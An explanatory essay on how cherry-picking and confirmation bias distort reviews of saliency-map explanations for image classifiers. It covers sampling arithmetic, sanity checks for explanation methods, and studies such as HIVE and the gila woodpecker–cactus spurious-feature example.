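# Cherry-picking and confirmation bias in reviewing a model's explanations, and what summary explanations can do about them

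## Explanations of single images and what reviewers conclude from them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into fixed classes, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose millions of adjustable numbers are set by training on labelled photographs. Nobody can tell from these numbers why the network assigned a particular photograph to a particular class. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain one prediction at a time, usually by highlighting the parts of the picture that influenced it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes such methods as the most common approach to explaining image classification.

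People use these coloured pictures to decide whether a model works for acceptable reasons. Anyone who does this is a reviewer, whether they built the model, audit it, are thinking of buying it or are only reading a paper about it. A test set may hold thousands of photographs, but the reviewer often sees explanations for only a handful. Somebody may have chosen that handful to make the model look good or bad, which is cherry-picking. The reviewer may also read the explanations as support for what they already believed, which is confirmation bias. How much harm either can do depends on how the explanations are produced.

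### From scores to saliency maps

A classifier outputs one score for each class. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest value becomes the prediction. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, gives examples from a network with 1,000 classes. The network's top class for a photograph of a dog beside a book was "greyhound", at 35 per cent. For an octopus on the sea floor, it was "eel", at 70 per cent, so a high probability doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

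A saliency map explains one such score for one picture by colouring each part of the picture according to its estimated importance to the score. There are two main ways to make a saliency map.

One way to explain a prediction is to cover parts of the picture and watch the score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map, and a sharp drop means the square is hiding something that mattered to the prediction. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell when the square hid the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball", since the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network finds the object itself or relies on the surroundings,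 and most reviewers still want to know this.

Covering part of the picture with a grey square requires no access to the inside of the network, but the network must be run again for each position of the square. The network also responds to the square itself, which is not part of the original picture. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

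The other way is to work backwards from the score. For each pixel one asks how much the score would move if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. That quantity is a derivative, or gradient, and the software that trains neural networks already has the machinery to compute it for all pixels in a single backward pass. Writing $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on picture $x$, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

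Raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested a reason: the derivative jumps about between versions of a picture that no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to make $n$ copies of the picture, add random noise $g_i$ to each, compute a map for each copy and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i)$$

SmoothGrad's developers recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They chose these settings by eye, because no accepted measure of a map's quality existed, so a SmoothGrad map may look convincing partly because the method was tuned to produce maps that look coherent to people. Display choices also matter. A few pixels have such extreme gradients that, unless one caps them, the rest of the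 map may come out almost black. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If black has the value zero, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the score depends on it.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network (the last one that still keeps track of position in the picture) holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every grid, averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the grids by weight and sets negative values to zero (the function ReLU):

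$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result looks like a soft blob when stretched to the size of the picture. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which they say takes orders of magnitude less computation than covering parts of the picture.

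These methods can disagree about the same prediction, and there is no known correct explanation to check them against. For the greyhound photograph in *Saliency Maps*, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book.

### A bird classifier that can be right because of a cactus

It helps to have a model with deliberately planted faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built one to study how practitioners debug image classifiers. They took a ResNet, a widely used type of network, already trained on the large general photograph collection ImageNet, and trained it further on bird photographs to distinguish ten species.

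One of the ten species is the gila woodpecker, which lives in the deserts of the south-western United States and Mexico and digs its nest holes in saguaro cacti. Photographs of it often include a cactus. Balayn and colleagues made this association perfect in the training set, where every photograph of a gila woodpecker contains a cactus and no photograph of another species does. Not all of the test photographs contain one. A network can classify every training photograph of a gila woodpecker correctly by responding to the cactus and ignoring the bird's barred back and grey head.

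The cactus is a spurious feature, meaning something in the image that is associated with the label in the data but has nothing to do with what the label means. When a gila woodpecker appears without a cactus and the model predicts another species, the mistake lowers the model's accuracy and somebody may investigate. When the cactus is present, the model predicts the right species and its accuracy rises. This is a hidden failure, a correct prediction made from a spurious or insufficient feature, and it can't be detected from accuracy figures. (Balayn and colleagues call hidden failures "implicit" and visible ones "explicit".) If 90 of 100 test photographs of the species include a cactus, a model that responds only to the cactus would score 90 per cent on that species, and all 90 correct predictions would be hidden failures.

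A feature can also belong to the bird and still not be enough to identify it. In the same study, the model identifies monk parakeets by the colour green alone, which works as long as no other species on the list is green. It identifies pine grosbeaks by the colour red, which works for males but fails for females, which are yellow. The hardest problem to catch is with hooded mergansers, which the model identifies by the water they swim on. The training and test photographs both show water, so the test set can't reveal the problem.

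Models can also learn spurious features that nobody planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results per class from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the same engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78 per cent of the doctors in the search results were men, while 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. The maps raised the suspicion of gender bias, but the count of the training images and the retraining make it believable.

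### Three steps from a map to a verdict

Imagine a reviewer who looks at saliency maps for six gila woodpecker photographs, sees the bird highlighted in all six and concludes that the model recognises the bird. The conclusion needs three things to be true:

1. The maps reflect what the model computed.
2. The reviewer reads the maps correctly.
3. What holds for the six images holds for the rest.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

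Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If an unfaithful map highlighted the woodpecker while the score depended on the cactus, our reviewer would reach a wrong conclusion without making a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person cannot detect this by inspection, because someone who already understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere.

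Selvaraju and colleagues used covering as their reference and compared it with the maps from several faster methods on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if two methods ordered the parts of a picture identically, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Grad-CAM did beat its competitors, as they report, but 0.254 is still weak agreement, and it gives a reviewer good reason to question how much any single map can support a conclusion.

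Even if a saliency map is faithful, the reviewer still has to turn coloured pixels into a statement about the model, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. As Müller points out, the map shows where the relevant information is but not what the network does with it. If the cactus pixels are highlighted, the network may be responding to the plant's shape, its spines or just a patch of green. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a single blob may cover both the woodpecker and the part of the cactus it clings to, and one reviewer will call that "the bird" and another "the cactus". *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers interpret saliency maps of agents that learn by trial and error, many of them playing video games. It found interpretations that no observation could refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen and mistaken it for an enemy. Its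 explanation is that researchers' expectations strongly shape how they interpret the highlighted patterns.

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. Memory can favour those beliefs too. He stresses that the bias is usually unwitting, and that it affects people with no stake in the answer as well as people defending a cherished belief. Knowing about the bias offers little protection against it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for text, reports that while preparing the experiment, its researchers rated a map as good when it marked the words they would have marked themselves.

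Confirmation bias, as Nickerson defines it, affects both how reviewers interpret a map and, before that, how they seek evidence, which includes choosing which maps to open and when to stop. A reviewer who trusts the bird classifier may stop after three reassuring pictures, and one who has heard about the cactus may open only photographs that contain a cactus.

Reviewers can also go wrong when they generalize from the images they have seen to the rest. Even if six maps are faithful, are read correctly and all show the model relying on the bird, the next sixty may show it relying on the plant. In an online experiment by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, saliency maps helped participants learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output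 on new images.

Cherry-picking undermines this inference. It means selecting, knowingly or not, the cases that favour a conclusion and presenting them as typical. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define it formally for another kind of explanation, counterfactuals, which list what would have to change for a model to decide differently. They rank all the explanations a procedure can produce for one case by a criterion fixed in advance, and count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not ranked first. In their example, a lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that changing only her gender would also have got her the loan.

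Their definition concerns several explanations of one case. The reviewer of an image classifier mostly sees one explanation for each of many images, but the same idea applies. If the stated rule is "twenty test photographs drawn at random", then swapping one of the twenty for a prettier one is cherry-picking, whatever the motive. If nobody stated a rule, the reader has nothing to check the selection against.

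Cherry-picking and confirmation bias are different faults, though they often occur together because a biased search produces a slanted selection without anyone intending it. A seller who knows that the model relies on cacti can cherry-pick without any confirmation bias, by showing six maps in which it does not. A reviewer can also draw images at random and still show confirmation bias by reading every ambiguous blob as the bird.

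A summary explanation is a statement, table or grouping computed from the explanations of many images. It gives how often or how strongly the model relies on something. In an example from Balayn and colleagues, the pixels that mattered were those of a cactus in 80 per cent of the images classified as gila woodpecker. Such a figure is an obvious alternative to six hand-picked images, but it is still computed from saliency maps, which may or may not be faithful to the model, and a person or program had to label the highlighted pixels "cactus" before anyone could count them. Which of the three steps can a summary repair: the match between map and model, the reading of the map, or the inference from the images seen to the rest?

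## Choosing which explanations to inspect

Whoever chooses which explanations a reviewer sees has more freedom than the reviewer can tell from the finished figure. For example, a developer may want to show that her bird classifier recognises gila woodpeckers from the bird itself. She chooses the photographs, the class to explain, the explanation method and its settings, the colours of the explanation map, and the threshold below which values are left blank. Each choice can change the reviewer's verdict, even though every map is a genuine output of the method.

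### One photograph, many maps

The choice of class matters because each map explains only one class's score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that divides a picture into segments, greys out random combinations of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. In one of its examples, a network gave a photograph 32 per cent for "electric guitar", 24 per cent for "acoustic guitar" and 21 per cent for "Labrador", and LIME produced a separate explanation for each. If someone published only the Labrador explanation, readers could easily mistake it for the reason behind the network's prediction, although Labrador was only the third-ranked class.

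The choice of method and settings leaves even more room for cherry-picking. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect damaged barley grains and applied 13 explanation methods to them, counting variants. LIME's map of a grain changed when they altered only how the software divided the picture into segments. Maps from other methods depend on the choice of a baseline picture for comparison, or of a rule for each type of layer in the network. A person has to choose the settings, because there is no single measure of a map's quality that a program could use to pick the best ones automatically.

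The developer then has to turn numbers into colours. Many methods return three values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which she must merge. Averaging them keeps the sign, so the map can show evidence against the class as well as for it, while taking the largest absolute value loses the sign. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, a map with weak values everywhere reaches the same darkest shade as a map with strong ones. Tětková and colleagues prefer one scale for the whole set of maps, fixed at the 99th percentile of the values so that a few extreme pixels don't determine it. The developer can also raise a threshold until a faint highlight on the cactus disappears.

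Two maps of the same picture can differ and both be correct. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarizes several years of work at Oregon State University, reports that for a significant number of images the classifier could reach a confident prediction in several ways. If the woodpecker's head alone is enough for a confident prediction, and so is the cactus, a map highlighting either one is accurate, and the developer can publish the one she prefers.

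Five methods with three settings each and two colour scales give 30 maps of a single photograph. A developer who looks through all 30 and prints the best is cherry-picking, though she may think she is finding the settings that work. She can avoid this by choosing the method, settings and display before she starts on the pictures she will report, and using the same ones for every picture.

### What ten pictures can reveal

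Suppose she does that, leaving only the choice of photographs. Of the maps for 1,000 test photographs, suppose 20 per cent look right, with the bird highlighted and the cactus dark. She then has 200 good maps to choose from for a ten-picture figure. If she drew ten maps at random instead, all ten would look right with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about once in ten million draws. A reader who sees ten good maps and doesn't know how she chose them can't tell this model from one whose maps nearly all look right.

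Random draws remove that problem, but a small random sample can still miss a lot. If a fault shows up in a share $p$ of the images, the chance that $n$ random images contain no instance of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 5 per cent of images, a reviewer who inspects ten images at random will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and one who inspects 30 will miss it 21 per cent of the time. A reviewer would need to inspect 59 images to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

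A reviewer who has found nothing can use the same formula to work out how common the fault could still be. The largest $p$ at which a sample of $n$ explanations would still have a 5 per cent chance of not containing the fault is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is a one-sided 95 per cent bound. For samples of 30 or more, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

| Random images inspected | Chance of missing a fault in 5% of images | Chance of missing a fault in 1% of images | Highest fault rate still compatible with finding none |
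|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 299 | almost 0% | 5% | 1% |

A reviewer who opens ten random maps and finds no fault can't rule out a fault that affects a quarter of all images. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume he recognises the fault every time it appears. If he overlooks half the instances, perhaps because he expects the model to be good, a fault in 5 per cent of images is as hard to find as one in 2.5 per cent, and he will miss it in ten images 78 per cent of the time. He may also dismiss a single odd map as noise and need to see the fault twice. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the 5 per cent fault at least twice, he needs to inspect 93 images, even if he recognises it every time.

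### How practitioners choose

Practitioners may not have time to open 93 maps. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five people who build image networks in industry to prepare for a tool called DeepFuse. One, who works on face detection, said that using such maps to show the strengths and weaknesses of a model's attention is in many cases "cherry picking". He explained that nobody can tell from a few examples whether they represent a real pattern or noise that is unlikely to recur.

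Others described similar difficulties. An engineer who builds a detector of fake receipts would like to see the map for every image, but laying out many maps takes programming effort, so he normally looks at only the misclassified images "or even fewer". Another works with more than 4,000 classes and can consider only a few major ones. A third complained that he had no way to measure how much a fault mattered to the dataset as a whole. Sun and colleagues recruited five people through a company notice and personal contacts, a sample too small and selective to show how common these habits are, though limited time would plausibly produce them.

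It makes sense for the receipt engineer to inspect mistakes, because they show where a model needs work. But if he inspects only mistakes, he can't find cases where the model is right for the wrong reason. With the imaginary model that responds only to cacti, he would open the ten woodpecker photographs without a cactus and none of the 90 that the model classified correctly by relying on one.

DeepFuse addresses this by processing every image in the validation set (labelled images that the developer uses to check the model). An object detector identifies objects in the highlighted area of each map, and the tool suggests whether the map is reasonable, which the reviewer can overrule. The screen separates correct from incorrect predictions, so hidden failures should appear in the group of correct predictions with unreasonable maps. How well this works depends on the detector, which can name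 only 80 everyday types of object, not including cacti.

### Random draws and the confusion matrix

A simple random draw is the obvious choice for a reviewer who can inspect only a small sample. The arithmetic above applies directly, and the share of faulty maps in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole set. A random draw also keeps the reviewer's expectations from affecting which maps are chosen, provided he doesn't redraw when he dislikes the result.

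The weakness of random sampling is that common cases make up most of the sample. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, a random sample of 30 photographs contains 1.5 mistakes on average, and 21 per cent of such samples contain none. A species that makes up 2 per cent of the test set is absent from more than half of samples this size.

A reviewer can avoid this by sampling maps at random within cells of the confusion matrix. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the photographs with that combination. For the ten bird species it has 100 cells, and the ten on the diagonal hold the correct predictions. Ten random maps from the cell "gila woodpecker, classified as gila woodpecker" may reveal hidden failures, and ten from a cell of mistakes may show what went wrong. Ten maps from every cell would be too many to review, so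 the reviewer still has to decide which cells matter, and he should do so before opening any maps.

The sample then no longer has the proportions of the test set, and the reviewer has to correct for that. Say the model classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 50 incorrectly, and he draws ten from each group. He finds the background highlighted in two of the ten correct cases and in eight of the ten mistakes. Pooling the 20 maps gives a rate of 50 per cent. Weighting each group by its size gives

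$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.23$$

so 23 per cent is the better estimate for the test set.

### Picking for variety

*Why Should I Trust You?* proposes another rule for people with limited patience. The number of explanations someone is willing to read is their budget, $B$, and the aim is to spend it on explanations that differ from one another. The procedure starts with a table $W$ that has a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as a word, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of case $i$. A feature's overall importance is

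$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and the value of a selection $V$ is the total importance of all features that appear in it at least once:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

A feature counts only once, so a second cactus picture adds nothing unless it also brings in a new feature. Finding the best selection is computationally infeasible for large sets, so the procedure repeatedly adds the case that raises $c(V)$ the most. This guarantees at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable value. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, which is why the method is called "submodular pick".

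The evidence for submodular pick comes from text classification. Crowd workers chose between two classifiers that sort documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was more accurate on held-out posts from the same newsgroups (94.0 against 88.6 per cent) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3 against 69.0 per cent), because it relied on accidental features of the posts, such as header words. Each worker saw explanations for six documents. Workers identified the classifier that was better on new web pages more often when submodular pick chose the documents than when the documents were drawn at random. With simulated users, the advantage of submodular pick was especially large when the user saw only a few explanations.

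The paper acknowledges that the method is incomplete for images. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but a segment of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, so someone has to decide which segments count as the same feature before a program can fill in the columns of $W$. The procedure also needs an explanation for every case before it can choose any. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes per image for a large network, or about a week for 1,000 images.

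Even with text, the reviewer learns which features occur but not how often. If all weights are 0 or 1, a feature that appears in 400 explanations has importance 20 and one that appears in four has importance 2, but each may appear in only one of the selected cases.

### Top-scoring examples

Researchers who study the inside of a network often use a different rule. They rank the inputs by a score, usually the activation of a neuron (the number that one small unit of the network outputs for a given input), and look at the top of the list. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes looking at the top nine images as common practice and warns that they may reflect only one of several kinds of feature to which the neuron responds. Even if all nine show snow, for example, the neuron may also respond to something else.

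Showing the inputs that activate a unit most strongly gives everyone with the same model and data the same examples, so reviewers can't pick the ones they like. It also reveals at once when a unit responds to something rare, which a random sample would mostly miss. But this rule can mislead systematically, because the top examples depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and mostly described historical events, and those from a sample of novels were about people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear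 but wrong explanation of the neuron.

To find out how general this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set held top-scoring sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten sets for neurons, against 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the top-ten sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

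Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of text fills its own region. The ten sentences furthest out in some direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators also contributed, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. Some directions do appear to have a stable meaning. In any single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs had a word frequency that rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased, and 1.9 per cent did so in all four collections.

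A related problem in image networks is that a neuron's description can fit the images that activate it most but not those further down the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a program for describing neurons in words, reports that the descriptions fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images quite well, while images from the top 1 and 5 per cent often showed only slightly related things. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the top images matter by switching off the neurons of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recording how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the top 15 images accounted for about 0.26 per cent of a neuron's total effect, and the top tenth of all images for 31 per cent. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, at lower activations, to dog-like animals, which a reviewer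 who saw only the top images would miss.

Descriptions also pass too easily when they are checked only against top-scoring examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that asking people whether a description fits the top images measures only recall, the share of those images that contain the described thing. "Animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to woodpeckers, because nobody looks at the images of other animals, which don't activate the neuron.

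Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compare descriptions with activations across all images instead. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. They therefore favour images that are likely to be informative, based on the neuron's activation and an estimate, from a model that takes little compute, of whether the concept is present. If an image has probability $q$ of selection where an even draw would give it probability $p$, they multiply its contribution by $p/q$, so an image with five times the usual chance of selection counts for a fifth as much. This is the same correction as the weighting of cells above, and it reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. A very uneven selection can still support a sound estimate, as long as the person who draws it knows the probabilities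 and every image has some chance of selection.

An improvement that takes less work is to show images from the bottom of the ranking alongside those from the top. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) still describes showing top images as common practice for features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once. In the paper's test, a language model had to guess which of two new images activated a feature more strongly. On a dataset of North American birds, it was right 66.3 per cent of the time after seeing top images and 73.0 per cent after also seeing low-activation images, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and network, by between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. Human reviewers may not benefit as much,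 but they would only have to look at a few more images.

### What hand-picked examples are good for

Hand-picking can still be legitimate. One faithful map of a gila woodpecker with the cactus highlighted is enough to refute the claim that the model never relies on the background, no matter how the reviewer found it. A reviewer who suspects the cactus can find such a map in minutes, while one who samples at random would have to inspect 299 images for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of them.

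Deliberately chosen examples can also teach people about a model's flaws. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes an experiment in which researchers purposely trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, one on a husky in snow and one on a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. A random sample of ten predictions might have included neither mistake. However, the students could not have learned from the chosen ten how often the model goes wrong, because the researchers had decided how many mistakes to include.

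Readers can use hand-picked examples properly only if they are told that the examples were hand-picked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is unusually open about this. The researchers traced the intermediate steps between a prompt and the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. They state that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that these are "undoubtedly a biased sample". They call the cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, without a guarantee that it operates elsewhere. Anthropic's summary adds that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

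Lindsey and colleagues also aimed to choose their cases before running the tests, in which they suppressed the features they had identified to see whether the model's output changed as predicted. This protects against picking cases because the test worked, though the cases still come from the quarter in which the method gave insight.

Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example shows why it helps to report how often a finding appears among the cases examined. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already had features active for "rabbit", the word that would end the line, and suppressing them changed the ending. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. Without that figure, readers might infer from the rabbit example that the model always plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model failed to plan in the other half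 or their method failed to detect it.

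## Judging whether one explanation looks right

Random selection keeps a developer from choosing flattering pictures, but somebody still has to interpret each map. Suppose a randomly chosen picture shows a gila woodpecker on a cactus, and the map highlights the bird. A reviewer who expects the classifier to be good will probably accept the map. If the map highlights the cactus instead, he may decide that the explanation method failed on this picture, while a colleague who already suspects that the classifier relies on the cactus will take the same map as confirmation.

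### What agreement with a map is worth

A map is plausible if it marks what the reviewer would have marked, and faithful if it shows what the model used. Reviewers can easily confuse the two because a map that matches their own idea of how to recognise a woodpecker also seems faithful.

A map that highlights the bird is evidence for a sound model only if a faulty model would have been less likely to produce it. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

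$$\frac{P(\text{bird highlighted} \mid \text{model relies on the bird})}{P(\text{bird highlighted} \mid \text{model relies on the cactus})}$$

Suppose the method highlights the bird in 90 per cent of pictures when the model relies on the bird, and in 80 per cent when it relies on the cactus, because the bird has sharp edges and the method tends to highlight edges. A reviewer who sees the bird highlighted should multiply his odds that the model relies on the bird by the ratio of these rates, 1.125. If he started at 50 per cent, he should move to about 53. If the ratio were 1, the map would give him no evidence about which of the two the model relies on, however sensible it looked.

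### Sensible maps from random networks

Reviewers rarely know either percentage, but they can find out what a method produces when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. A method that explains what the network learned should give very different maps once the weights are random.

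Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

Other methods were harder to judge. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, these maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the signs of the values were kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Many displays show only absolute values, so a reviewer looking at them would miss the change.

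In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero, where a person would expect it. The paper also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training data. Some of the maps look strikingly similar to that output.

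*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the verdict on particular methods, arguing that the results depend on the images. It describes tasks in which each picture holds several objects and only one determines the label. In these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. But when a picture has a single prominent object, almost any method that follows the picture's content will highlight that object.

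Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the weight test for a newer type of network, finds that the maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the change only shows that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does can still leave out the cactus.

### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

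*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe a prediction when they see one of four types of explanation for it. Only Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network after training. BagNet classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small regions, so its heatmap for a class shows that evidence. ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with patches learned from training photographs, ten for each bird species, and adds up weighted similarity scores. ProtoTree also uses learned patches, but checks for them one after another along the branches of a decision tree until it reaches a species.

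In Kim and colleagues' agreement task, participants saw one photograph at a time with a prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names and mostly used bird species, so that participants would have to rely on the explanation rather than on what they knew. Each study had 50 participants, recruited online.

| Explanation and images | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Ratio |
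|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second, giving a ratio that works like the one for the woodpecker. When a participant believed a bird prediction shown with a Grad-CAM map, the odds that the prediction was correct rose by only 8 per cent. Participants differed widely, with standard deviations between 21 and 36 percentage points.

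People can misread evidence even when a model bases its prediction on it. BagNet and the two patch-based models compute their predictions from the evidence they display, so unfaithful maps can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar ProtoTree's patches were to the matching regions of the photograph, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores.

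Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Confirmation bias or trust in the machine?

Kim and colleagues call the result confirmation bias because participants who saw an explanation tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was right. Nickerson defines the term more narrowly, as a bias toward something the person already believes. Few participants could have had a belief about the bird's species, since they never saw its name, and the published analysis doesn't compare their beliefs before and after the explanation.

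Automation bias would produce the same numbers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, describe it as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. If a reviewer distrusts the model, confirmation bias should make her reject too many good predictions, while automation bias should still make her more likely to accept bad ones. HIVE did not compare participants who trusted the model with those who distrusted it. It also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

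Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well a Grad-CAM map covered the labelled object. This is evidence against the idea that they simply looked for maps that marked what they would have marked. However, someone telling similar birds apart may look for a particular wing or beak, so coverage of the whole bird is only a rough measure of what participants expected to see.

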